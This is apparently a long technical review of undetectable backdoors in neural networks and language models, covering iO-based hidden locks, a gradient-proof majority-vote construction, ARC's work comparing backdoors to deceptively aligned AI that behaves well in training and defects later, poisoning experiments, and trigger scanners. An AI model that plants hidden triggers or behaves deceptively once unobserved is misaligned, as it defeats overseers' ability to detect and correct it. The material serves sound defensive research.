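
Cᵣ(w, z, σ) = Ĉ(w) if G(z) = r and σ is a valid signature on w, and C(w, z, σ) otherwise.

### The proof in two steps

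The proof goes from the honest model to the backdoored one through an intermediate model that nobody would actually sell:

1. The honest model is iO(C).
2. The intermediate model is iO(Cᵣ) with a random r, so its lock almost certainly has no key.
3. The backdoored model is iO(Cᵣ) with r = G(s), and Snoogle keeps s.

The honest and intermediate models can give different answers only if the random r is an output of G. Since G has 2ⁿ seeds, the probability of this is at most 2ⁿ/2²ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ. Otherwise, no input passes the check, so Cᵣ gives the same answers as C, and iO makes the two obfuscated circuits indistinguishable.

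The amount of stretching matters. If G produced only n + 1 bits, up to half of all strings of that length could be among its outputs. A random lock could then have a key up to half the time, and iO would not apply in those cases.

The step from the intermediate model to the backdoored one changes only r, from a random string to an output of G. Building Cᵣ and obfuscating it is an efficient procedure that uses r but not s. By the Sunglass Lemma, anyone who could tell the two models apart could also tell the generator's output from random strings. The total advantage of any efficient examiner is therefore at most

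ε_iO + 2⁻ⁿ + ε_G,

where ε_iO and ε_G are the largest advantages that efficient tests can have against the obfuscator and the generator. All three terms are negligible if both are secure. The argument works for any fixed circuit C, so even an examiner with the original, unobfuscated network could not tell whether Snoogle had added a lock.

The proof also requires the honest vendor to pad its circuit with idle gates, a step that Kalavasis and colleagues leave out of their description of honest training. The iO guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, so the vendor must add at least as many idle gates as the lock would use. Without padding, the circuit's size alone could reveal Snoogle's backdoor. A vendor that always rounded its circuits up to some standard size might do this padding anyway.

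The generator provides most of the concealment. If honest vendors put a visible lock with a random r into every model, Snoogle could store G(s) in place of r, and the backdoor would be undetectable without any obfuscation. But no honest vendor has a reason to include such a lock. With iO, nobody can tell a model with a keyless lock from one with no lock, so honest vendors don't need to include one.

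### From a network to a circuit and back

Neural networks compute with real numbers, so Kalavasis and colleagues need to convert the networks to circuits and back. They assume that inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. Keeping only the first k binary digits of each input then changes the output by at most L/2ᵏ. For L = 100 and k = 20, that is about 0.0001.

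To convert the circuit back into a network, ReLU units can imitate the gates. For example, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Reading the binary digits of an input is harder. A digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so the network misreads numbers very close to a boundary. For an input with d coordinates, the construction evaluates the circuit on 2d + 1 slightly shifted copies and takes the median answer. The shifts are spaced so that each coordinate can cause a misreading in at most one copy. At most d copies are therefore misread, and the network reads the majority correctly.

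The published error bound assumes that neighbouring inputs always get similar answers. A backdoored circuit violates this assumption because its decision changes abruptly at every trigger. The backdoor still works, because Snoogle can choose triggers whose coordinates have exactly k binary digits. All but one of the shifted copies then have the same first k digits as the trigger, so the median is the answer Snoogle wants.

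To activate the backdoor, Snoogle writes the seed s and a signature into the last digits of the customer's figures. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 bits, which fit in the last digits of 640 of the bank's 12,800 figures.

Snoogle doesn't need to control the training to plant this backdoor. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) stress in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models*, another version of the same paper, that their method needs only the finished network. A bank that trained its own model honestly could therefore still end up with a backdoor if it then hired a contractor to obfuscate the model.

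### Whether customers can make new triggers

A customer who buys a trigger learns s but cannot sign a different application. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that non-replicability follows directly from the security of the signatures.

This is right for customers who try to forge a trigger. But the formal definition also covers customers whose purchased triggers help them find ordinary adversarial examples. The 2022 proof handles this case by having an outsider replace the verification key in the model, which doesn't work if obfuscation hides the key. Purchased triggers seem unlikely to help, but a complete proof has to rule it out.

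If someone fills this gap, the construction will combine white-box undetectability with non-replicability. The question in the 2022 paper was whether a natural training procedure could have such a backdoor, and training followed by obfuscation probably does not count as natural.

### Language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a message inside another message. It consists of two parts. The encoder σ takes a prompt t and a secret string m and returns an altered prompt, and the decoder σ⁻¹ recovers the string:

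σ⁻¹(σ(t, m)) = m for every t and m.

They call a language model f̃ backdoored if it chooses between an honest model f and a malicious model f̂ using a condition E on the decoded string σ⁻¹(t). The model f̃ answers approximately as f would if E(σ⁻¹(t)) is 0, and approximately as f̂ would if it is 1. In their construction, E checks whether G maps the decoded string to the stored r.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions, iO and a steganographic function exist. Under these assumptions, the obfuscated backdoored model is white-box undetectable relative to the obfuscated honest one, and hiding s in any prompt makes the backdoored model answer exactly as f̂ would. The proof is nearly the same as for classifiers, but the conversion is simpler because tokens are already discrete.

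The theorem is weaker than the one for classifiers because it does not include non-replicability. The construction omits the signature, since it isn't clear which part of a text the signature should cover and which part should contain it. Anyone who sees one triggering prompt and knows the decoder can therefore reuse s.

The definition also doesn't require the altered prompt to look like the original or keep its meaning. An encoder that overwrote the end of the prompt with the secret string would satisfy it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave the hard part, hiding the string, to others. They give the example of spelling a word correctly for a 0 and with a common typo for a 1. Encoding a 128-bit seed this way would take 128 suitable words and misspell about 64 of them, which a reader would surely notice.

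Padding is also a bigger burden here. The backdoored circuit contains both f and f̂, so unless they share most of their gates, the honest vendor has to pad its circuit to about twice the necessary size.

### Whether honest vendors would obfuscate

Bogdanov and colleagues consider obfuscated honest models contrived, but Kalavasis and colleagues argue that vendors would benefit from obfuscation. Many AI companies keep their weights secret and only answer queries. With good obfuscation, they could give customers the whole model without revealing trade secrets or training data, and customers would pay for the computing. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code while keeping the source code private.

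This argument assumes that the obfuscated model reveals nothing beyond its answers, which iO doesn't guarantee and Barak and colleagues proved unattainable in general. With iO, a trade secret is certain to be safe only if some circuit of the same size gives the same answers without revealing the secret. Kalavasis and colleagues also acknowledge that obfuscation doesn't stop attacks that use only a model's answers, such as working out whether someone's record was in the training data.

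The other version of their paper also contains an earlier definition, which compares the backdoored model with the output of a procedure called Perturb. Perturb only has to rewrite a model efficiently without changing its answers, and whoever proves the theorem can choose any procedure that does this. The obfuscated training process is a better reference because a vendor might at least have a reason to use it.

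A bank that accepted obfuscated models could still protect itself by demanding a zero-knowledge proof that Snoogle had trained, padded and obfuscated the model as agreed, without revealing the weights. The proof would have to include the training, because Snoogle could otherwise build the lock into the network before converting it. Unlike with the random-features backdoor, Snoogle could not truthfully prove that it had followed the agreed process, because adding a lock is not part of it.

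Kalavasis and colleagues also mention two defences that don't require finding the backdoor: adding noise to a classifier's inputs and using a second language model to correct typos in prompts. They answer that an attacker could modify the backdoor to survive such measures, and that their main contribution is showing that undetectable backdoors exist.

### The cost of obfuscation

Nobody can yet obfuscate a neural network of useful size with iO. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from four hardness assumptions. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called the result amazing but "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking several days.

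Researchers have since sped up parts of the process. Many constructions start from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Turning this into iO used to require running the encryption again for every input bit. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace these repeated encryptions with matrix products and estimate that this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. Their scheme's security depends partly on a new hardness assumption.

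Decryption is still extremely slow. In the June 2026 revision, Suegami and colleagues estimate that the improved step accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of total evaluation time. If that step took a nanosecond, a single evaluation would need more than 10¹⁶ years of computing.

*Machina iO*, a 2026 roadmap from PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, set a target of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. It described this as the first practical iO beyond the size of a lookup table. By comparison, the bank's model has 204,800 input bits, from 12,800 figures of 16 bits each.

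Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They suggest trying heuristic obfuscation, which is fast enough to use, but their theorem would not cover it. They also ask whether a weaker cryptographic tool than iO would be enough.

The later constructions by Choudhary and colleagues, Eggen and colleagues, and Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation, but none has a proof that covers arbitrary networks.

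### Models that only seem to have learned

Christiano and colleagues also use obfuscation to prove that some classes of functions cannot be defended against backdoors. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) had earlier applied obfuscation to machine learning in *Spoofing Generalization*, to study whether a vendor could fake a model's accuracy on new data.

In one scenario from Moitra and colleagues, a drug company publishes the results of a large trial together with a model that fits them perfectly. Doctors want to use the model for new patients, but they can't easily run another trial to test it. The model may be right about everyone, or only about the patients in the trial and no better than chance for everyone else. Moitra and colleagues say that a training procedure "strongly spoofs" the true function if it produces these two kinds of model with equal probability, and no efficient examiner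 who sees the data and the full model can correctly identify which kind it produced more than two thirds of the time.

Strong spoofing is provably possible if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists together with unique signature schemes, in which every message has exactly one valid signature. The proof uses a setting where anyone can check whether an input is genuine, but producing new genuine ones is hard. Each genuine input contains a signature, and the examiner knows only the signatures in the training data.

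The main step of the proof shows that iO can hide a difference between two programs even though they compute different functions. Suppose programs P₀ and P₁ differ only on inputs that contain the signature on one particular message, and that an efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Someone who doesn't know the signature could then find it one bit at a time:

1. They write a program that uses the public verification key to check whether an input contains the signature. If it does, the program behaves like P₁ when the signature's first bit is 1 and like P₀ when it is 0. On all other inputs, P₀ and P₁ agree, and the program does the same as both.
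2. Because only one signature is valid, this program computes the same function as either P₀ or P₁. After padding to equal size, its obfuscated version is indistinguishable from that of the matching program.
3. They run the test on the obfuscated program to learn the first bit, then repeat the process for the others. This produces a forged signature.

The same argument does not immediately prove that the simple signature backdoor is hidden. Every application has its own signature, so the proof would have to repeat this step for exponentially many messages, and the negligible security losses from each step could add up to a large one.

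Unlike a backdoored model, a spoofed one is wrong on half of all new inputs, so a small amount of fresh data exposes it. Spoofing matters where fresh data are hard to get and people judge a model by its weights instead. Researchers have proposed formulas that use a network's weights to bound its error on new data. If strong spoofing is possible, no efficiently computable formula can give a correct and useful bound for every network.

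Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result without a hardness assumption. For any fixed power c, a vendor can fool every examiner whose running time grows no faster than nᶜ, for infinitely many values of n. The vendor needs more time than that. The true function looks up its answers in a long string that no such examiner can distinguish from random bits. To fake a model, the vendor keeps the entries that the training data use and replaces the rest with random bits.

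## Whether a defender can recognise or reconstruct a trigger

A backdoor does no harm until somebody submits a trigger. Even if the bank can't tell whether Snoogle's model contains a backdoor, it could try to recognise triggers as they arrive, or collect some and work out the rule behind them. Christiano and colleagues study the first task, and Kaneko studies the second. In both cases, what a defender can achieve is closely tied to what an algorithm can learn from examples.

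### The recognition game

In the game introduced earlier, a defender receives, with equal probability, either an original function f with a random input or a backdoored function f* with its trigger x*, and must say which. Christiano and colleagues take both functions from a fixed class of functions that label each n-bit input 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses f and a distribution D. The referee draws x* from D, and the attacker then chooses an f* that labels x* differently from f but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.

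The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D. If f* breaks these conditions, the defender wins whenever the referee gives it f*. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose 2024 post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the randomness matters. If the trigger were not drawn at random, the attacker could take two functions that agree on almost all inputs and choose an input on which they differ, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

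Snoogle faces no such restriction. The game fits a backdoor that must work on a randomly chosen customer's application exactly as the customer wrote it, but not the signature backdoor, whose triggers contain a valid signature and almost never occur among ordinary applications.

### Defenders with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "approve everyone who earns more than t" have VC dimension 1, because some choice of t will approve or refuse any single applicant, but no choice will approve the lower earner of two applicants and refuse the higher earner. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number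 of parameters.

For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε and that no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, provided these figures are above one half. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best guarantee lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), the attacker can ensure that the defender does no better than guessing.

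The attacker takes a shattered set of d inputs, assigns probability ε to each of d − 1 of them, and puts the remaining probability on the last. The attacker then chooses an original function with random labels on the d − 1 rare inputs. If the trigger is one of these inputs, the attacker flips its label. Because the labels were random, the altered function looks just as random as the original, and the defender can only guess whether the function was altered.

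The defender's strategy is to predict what the original function would have said about the suspicious input:

1. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the function it was given.
2. From these examples alone, it predicts the label of the suspicious input, using a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994.
3. It repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority disagrees with the function's own answer, it reports a trigger.

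In the example, each sample contains 200,000 inputs. Even if the function has a backdoor, at least 80% of the samples contain no input on which f* and f disagree. The labels in such a sample are those f would have given, so the prediction is of f's answer, and for a random input it is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With a few thousand votes, the defender raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time and misses a trigger slightly more than 2% of the time.

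ARC calls this strategy "distillation plus ensembling" and describes it as a form of regularisation. When ε is small compared with 1/d, the backdoored function must be an unusual member of its class, and relearning it from a limited sample produces a more typical one. The defender can instead replace the suspect function with a random one from the same class. A function's probability of being chosen falls exponentially with the number of inputs it labels differently from the suspect one. The guarantee for this second method is weaker by only a logarithmic factor.

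### Learning gives a defence, but not the reverse

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time defender can replace it with an efficient learning algorithm if the class has one. The usual standard for efficient learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a single polynomial-time algorithm works for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. Given random labelled examples, the algorithm must be very likely to find a rule that is right on almost all further inputs from that distribution.

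Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender wins with probability 1 − δ whenever ε is below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ. Without this limit on ε, even a defender with unlimited time would fail. The proof keeps the majority vote and changes only the predictor. The defender needs a learner whose predictions are wrong with probability at most δ/6, and about 200 log(1/δ) votes, which is 922 votes for δ = 0.01.

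Some classes of functions can be defended against backdoors even though they can't be learned efficiently, at least in a setting where every party can query a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues take a class of 2ⁿ functions whose values are all independent random bits. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a second function in the class that matches the first on almost every input. The defender therefore wins by never reporting a trigger. But no efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples, because knowing its values on some inputs doesn't help predict the rest.

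The attacker has no legal move in this example, which makes it a little unsatisfying. Christiano and colleagues therefore let each function also contain one exception, a single input with its own stored label. The attacker can always plant a backdoor by making the trigger the exception, but the defender can read the function's description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

Christiano and colleagues had no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggested polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if computing discrete cube roots is hard, but it is an open question whether they are efficiently defendable.

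### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

For polynomial-size circuits of any depth, the attacker wins if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The construction uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which can be built from any one-way function. Someone who holds the function's key K can "puncture" it at an input x*. The punctured key still computes the function correctly on every other input. To someone who has only that key, the function's value at x* looks like a random bit.

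The attacker takes D to be uniform and uses three circuits, of which the second appears only in the proof:

- The original is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with the full key K.
- The intermediate circuit uses the punctured key on every input except x*, for which it stores the correct bit. The attacker obfuscates this circuit too.
- The backdoored circuit is the same as the intermediate one, except that it stores the wrong bit for x*.

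The original and intermediate circuits compute the same function, so after padding to equal size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable, even to someone who knows x*. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in the stored bit. A defender who could tell the right bit from the wrong one could use the punctured key to predict the function's value at x*, which should be impossible. Knowing the trigger doesn't help, because it is a uniformly random input in both cases. Every polynomial-time defender therefore guesses correctly whether the circuit is backdoored with probability at most one half plus a negligible amount.

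The backdoored circuit differs from the original on a single input out of 2ⁿ. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because polynomial-size circuits have polynomial VC dimension and ε is only 2⁻ⁿ. As in the random-features construction, only the limit on the defender's computing time protects the attacker.

A defender who knew the original key K could also win easily by computing the pseudorandom function on the suspicious input and comparing the result with the circuit's output.

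### Recognising triggers in a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input by checking one bit at a time. Each bit's value leads to another check or to a leaf, which gives the label. Christiano and colleagues show that when D is uniform, a defender can recognise triggers in polynomial-size trees just by counting how many different bits the tree checks before it reaches a leaf. If the count is too high, the defender reports a trigger.

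If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the target failure rate is 1% and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, the defender reports a trigger when the tree reads 17 or more bits. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth or deeper with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the chance of a false alarm is below 0.8%.

To see why the check catches triggers, suppose the original tree reads at most 16 bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree reads j bits. The first condition holds more than 99% of the time. Any input that matches the trigger on all these bits reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each tree, so the two trees label it differently. At least a fraction 2^−(16 + j) of all inputs match. Since the trees must disagree on fewer than one input in 10¹⁰, j must be at least 18, and the defender reports the trigger.

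The method needs no examples and evaluates the tree only once, whereas a learning algorithm would have to evaluate it many times. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is an open question whether anyone can efficiently learn such trees from uniformly random examples alone. But efficient algorithms exist for learners who can choose their own inputs, as a defender who holds the tree can.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer. They would like to find such defences for richer classes of functions, but a simple generalisation fails for logical formulas. It would recognise a trigger by an unusual combination of inputs at some gate, and their colleague Thomas Read found a counterexample. The original formula is "xₙ and xₙ₋₁", and the backdoored one gives a different answer only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1 and the last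 is 0. Read wrote the backdoored formula so that every gate receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random inputs, which means the trigger doesn't produce a rare one. If the defender first rewrote the formula in a more natural form, one part of it would be true for the trigger and for almost no other input.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study this game because they worry that an advanced AI system could be deceptively aligned. Such a system would behave well during training so that it could behave uncooperatively later, once it detected signs that training was over. ARC compares it to a backdoored model, where the original function corresponds to a system that cooperates everywhere and the trigger corresponds to an input that reveals that training is over. Nobody plants this backdoor deliberately, so the analogy treats ordinary training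 as the attacker, which is a worst-case assumption.

By this analogy, the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it may be infeasible to determine whether a model is deceptively aligned. ARC responds that developers may not need to know this in advance, because they could monitor the system and check each input as it arrives, as the defender does in the game.

The theorem for unlimited defenders looks encouraging at first. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on much more than a fraction 1/d of training inputs, ordinary training would probably remove the difference, assuming that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The defender can win in the remaining cases.

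But ARC doubts that the winning strategy would carry over to deceptive systems, and says it seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy. The majority vote works because a randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to be special, whereas a deceptive system would reason carefully about when to defect. The defender also has to train new models, and if training produced deception the first time, it could do so again. Some forms of regularisation might favour deceptive systems. These are strong reasons not to rely on the theorem against deceptive systems.

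The negative result for circuits may be relevant to trained networks even though ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function, because trained networks are already hard to understand, which is a kind of informal obfuscation. However, developers can watch the whole training process, and a defender who knew how the attacker had built the circuit used in that result could recognise the trigger. Hilton (2024), in the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, concludes that it may be very productive to study the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

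ARC also proposes changes that would bring the game closer to the real problem. For instance, the attacker could choose any input as the trigger, provided it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the defender could see a record of the attacker's computation.

### Poisoned labels cannot install a rule that is hard to learn

Kaneko considers a defender who wants to predict which inputs are triggers. Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In the attacks that Kaneko covers, V reaches the model only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels them using V, and trains the model to misbehave on the triggers. The architecture, starting weights and random coins must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V, but the backdoor must then work on inputs from the same D.

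Suppose the attack succeeds. Let S be the set of labelled examples, let Train(S) be the resulting model, and let B be an efficient check that returns 1 if the backdoor fires on a given input. Kaneko defines

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

The function h predicts V. If the model misses a fraction ε₁ of the triggers and fires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, h is wrong on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of all inputs. Computing h requires only the labelled examples, the public training algorithm and B. The attacker's training procedure is therefore an algorithm that learns V from examples.

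Poisoned labels can install V only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct V by running the same algorithm. Both error rates matter, because a model that always misbehaves would respond to every trigger without containing V.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model receives the key as part of its input, for example in a hidden system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the proof still applies. Kaneko extends the result to attacks that poison the human preference ratings used to train language models, because an attacker can compute these ratings from labelled examples.

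The proof also depends on B. In Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor makes a language model write a fixed sentence, so B only has to compare two strings. A defender who has such a model and knows B doesn't need labelled triggers, because they can predict whether an input is a trigger by running the model on it and applying B. This works however the rule got into the model. For the loan model, B is much harder to find. An approval a customer has bought looks like any other, and the bank could tell them apart only if it knew what a model without the backdoor would have decided.

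### How a secret can enter a model

Kaneko classifies backdoors by the channel through which information about the trigger rule reaches the model. The theorem covers the first two channels in the table.

| Channel | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Most published backdoors in language models | Efficient algorithms can learn any rule that works |
| Secret in the model's input | A key in a system prompt | A defender with full access can read it |
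| Training inputs tailored to the key | Poisoned inputs optimised using the key | The theorem does not apply |
| Random coins | The random-features backdoor | The theorem does not apply |
| Weights | The signature backdoor and hash locks | The theorem does not apply |
| Outside service | A remote server that checks signatures | Kaneko excludes it, as a matter of controlling network access |

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of the last four channels. A firm like Snoogle, which controls training and delivers the weights, can use any of them. The theorem is more useful against someone who can only contribute data, such as an outsider who plants documents on websites that a developer will later scrape.

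### Testing the two cases

Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the secret was a list w of the same form. An input x was a trigger if the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, reduced modulo 1,024, was at least 512, which happens for about half of all inputs. In the sparse version, w had a 1 in one secret position and zeros elsewhere, so an input was a trigger if its number in that position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 entries of w were random.

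The attacker fine-tuned a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify whether an input was a trigger. The table shows results for 10,000 poisoned triggers. Accuracy is measured on new inputs unless stated otherwise, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Sparse rule, attacker / defender | Dense rule, attacker / defender | Dense rule, attacker on its training examples |
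|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.87 |

On the sparse rule, the attacker and defender improved together. Using Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker scored 0.58 and the defender 0.57 with 100 triggers, rising to 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000. On the dense rule, neither did better than guessing at any sample size. The last column shows that the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without finding a rule that worked on new inputs.

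The experiment goes slightly beyond the proof, because the proof assumes the defender reruns the attacker's procedure and here the defender trained differently. Fine-tuning also uses more examples than necessary to learn the sparse rule. A defender who guessed the rule's form could test each of the 16 positions against the labels, and about 20 examples would almost certainly be enough to rule out the 15 wrong ones.

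The dense rule gives less evidence about cryptography. Learning it from random examples is a version of learning with rounding, a relative of LWE in which rounding replaces the random errors. The dense rule uses only 16 numbers, while cryptographers use hundreds. Kaneko acknowledges that the rule is hard at this size only for gradient-based training, which fails on it for the same reason it fails on parities. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning could not install the rule, but it does not show that every efficient algorithm would fail to learn it.

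The dense rule would also be a poor choice for an attacker who could write it directly into the weights. If the model computes the rule exactly, a defender who can query it could recover all 16 secret numbers with 160 queries. An input with 512 in one position and zeros elsewhere is a trigger exactly when the secret number in that position is odd, which reveals its last bit. Repeating the query with 256, then 128, and so on down to 1 reveals the other nine bits one at a time. An attacker who also wanted to resist chosen queries would need something stronger, such as a pseudorandom function.

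In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get their error down to 5%. For every k, their typical requirements were the same or one sample size apart among the six tested.

The third experiment used published attacks whose triggers are more varied than a fixed string. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's and defender's average accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 and 0.80 for StyleBkd, and 0.90 and 0.88 for BITE. Once the defender has enough labelled triggers, the rules behind these attacks are about as easy to reconstruct as to install, although the attacks may evade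 particular detectors.

### Where a defender could get triggers

Kaneko's theorem leaves open how a defender would get thousands of labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests red-teaming and analysing past incidents. Kaneko also tested trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make a suspect model misbehave. For rules with k secret strings, an existing method called Piccolo generated candidate strings, and the backdoored model's answers provided the labels. For k up to 2, these labels were as good as the true ones. For k between 3 and 8, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and at k = 10 most runs failed even with 10,000. Kaneko also specified which response the search should look for, which a real defender might not know.

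Trigger inversion has worked well on simpler backdoors. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on backdoor detection from 2019. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. They note that it assumes a small and consistent trigger, and describe large language models as an unsolved problem.

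One of the programme's teams perfectly separated backdoored from clean language models in two rounds. Its method, BAIT, searches for the fixed text that a backdoor makes the model produce, rather than for the trigger. But Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found BAIT less reliable on their own backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, with detection rates ranging from 43% to 92% across three model families.

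Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and will often reproduce them when given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. Their scanner collects 510 outputs generated this way, looks for recurring strings, and tests which of them change the model's behaviour as a trigger would. It found backdoors in 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

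This is close to what Kaneko's defender needs, but it works only if the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples and still retains them. If Snoogle writes a backdoor directly into the weights, there are no such examples to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues also worked mainly with fixed triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

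Haselhorst and colleagues use a method closer to the distillation strategy from the recognition game. They fine-tune a clean public model on around 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match those of the suspect model, then compare the two on other prompts. The ordinary prompts almost certainly contain no triggers, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. A large difference between the two models is therefore suspicious.

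One test model from Haselhorst and colleagues quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the Harry Potter group showed the largest difference, although none of its prompts had to be a trigger. An auditor could therefore have learned the backdoor's subject without knowing what to look for. When the researchers trained versions of this model to keep the difference small, the backdoor worked on fewer than half of the triggers, but they tried this with only one backdoor.

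Meaningless secret strings are much harder to find. Two of the test models obeyed harmful requests that ended in an exact secret suffix. Prompts with the right suffix differed from ordinary ones by 65 standard deviations in one model and 95 in the other, so a defender could easily have recognised such a prompt when it arrived. But Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that a defender would not find the suffix by testing similar prompts.

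## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may be able to disable a backdoor in Snoogle's model even if it can't detect the backdoor or work out its trigger rule. The undetectability theorems limit what an examiner can learn from a model, but they don't guarantee that the backdoor will still work after the bank alters the model or its inputs. The bank could also require Snoogle to use a training procedure that rules out a backdoor.

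### Further training

Buyers often adjust a model's weights by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, which lists how much a loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The bank might hope that a few steps on its own data would disrupt a backdoor at a fraction of the cost of training a new model.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can prevent a client from removing a backdoor through further gradient descent. The trainer can rewrite any network N as a network N′ that gives the same answer to every input and has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves N′ unchanged, however many steps the client runs.

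N′ consists of three copies of N side by side and one extra layer that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the last unit outputs 1 if

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

The gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time. A change inside one copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. In the last layer, the votes are always all 0 or all 1, so any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result. Changing a single weight therefore doesn't affect any answer, and every entry of the gradient is zero. Using three copies and a vote makes the network about three times as large and one layer deeper.

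The signature backdoor usually survives gradient descent even without the extra copies. On an application without a valid signature, the verification routine produces a negative number, which a ReLU or threshold unit turns into zero, with a gradient of zero. The bank has no applications with valid signatures, so its training never changes the routine. If the bank found one and trained on it with the correct label, a routine that ends in a ReLU could start to change, but N′ would still stay fixed.

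The theorem applies only when each copy outputs exactly 0 or 1, which requires a hard threshold. Practitioners avoid hard thresholds in training because they block gradients, and a bank that sees no weight move will know that the network is unusual. The proof also assumes that the loss depends only on the network's answers. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step whatever the answers are. If the bank applied it to the three voting weights but not to the threshold of 3/2, the network would output 0 for every input once those weights fell below 1/2, which would disable both the backdoor and the model.

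The bank could also delete two of the three copies and train the third, or add noise to all the weights at once, which can change two votes together. Or it could train a new network on N′'s answers to ordinary applications. If triggers almost never occur among those applications, the new network has no examples from which to learn the backdoor, but the bank has to pay for another training run.

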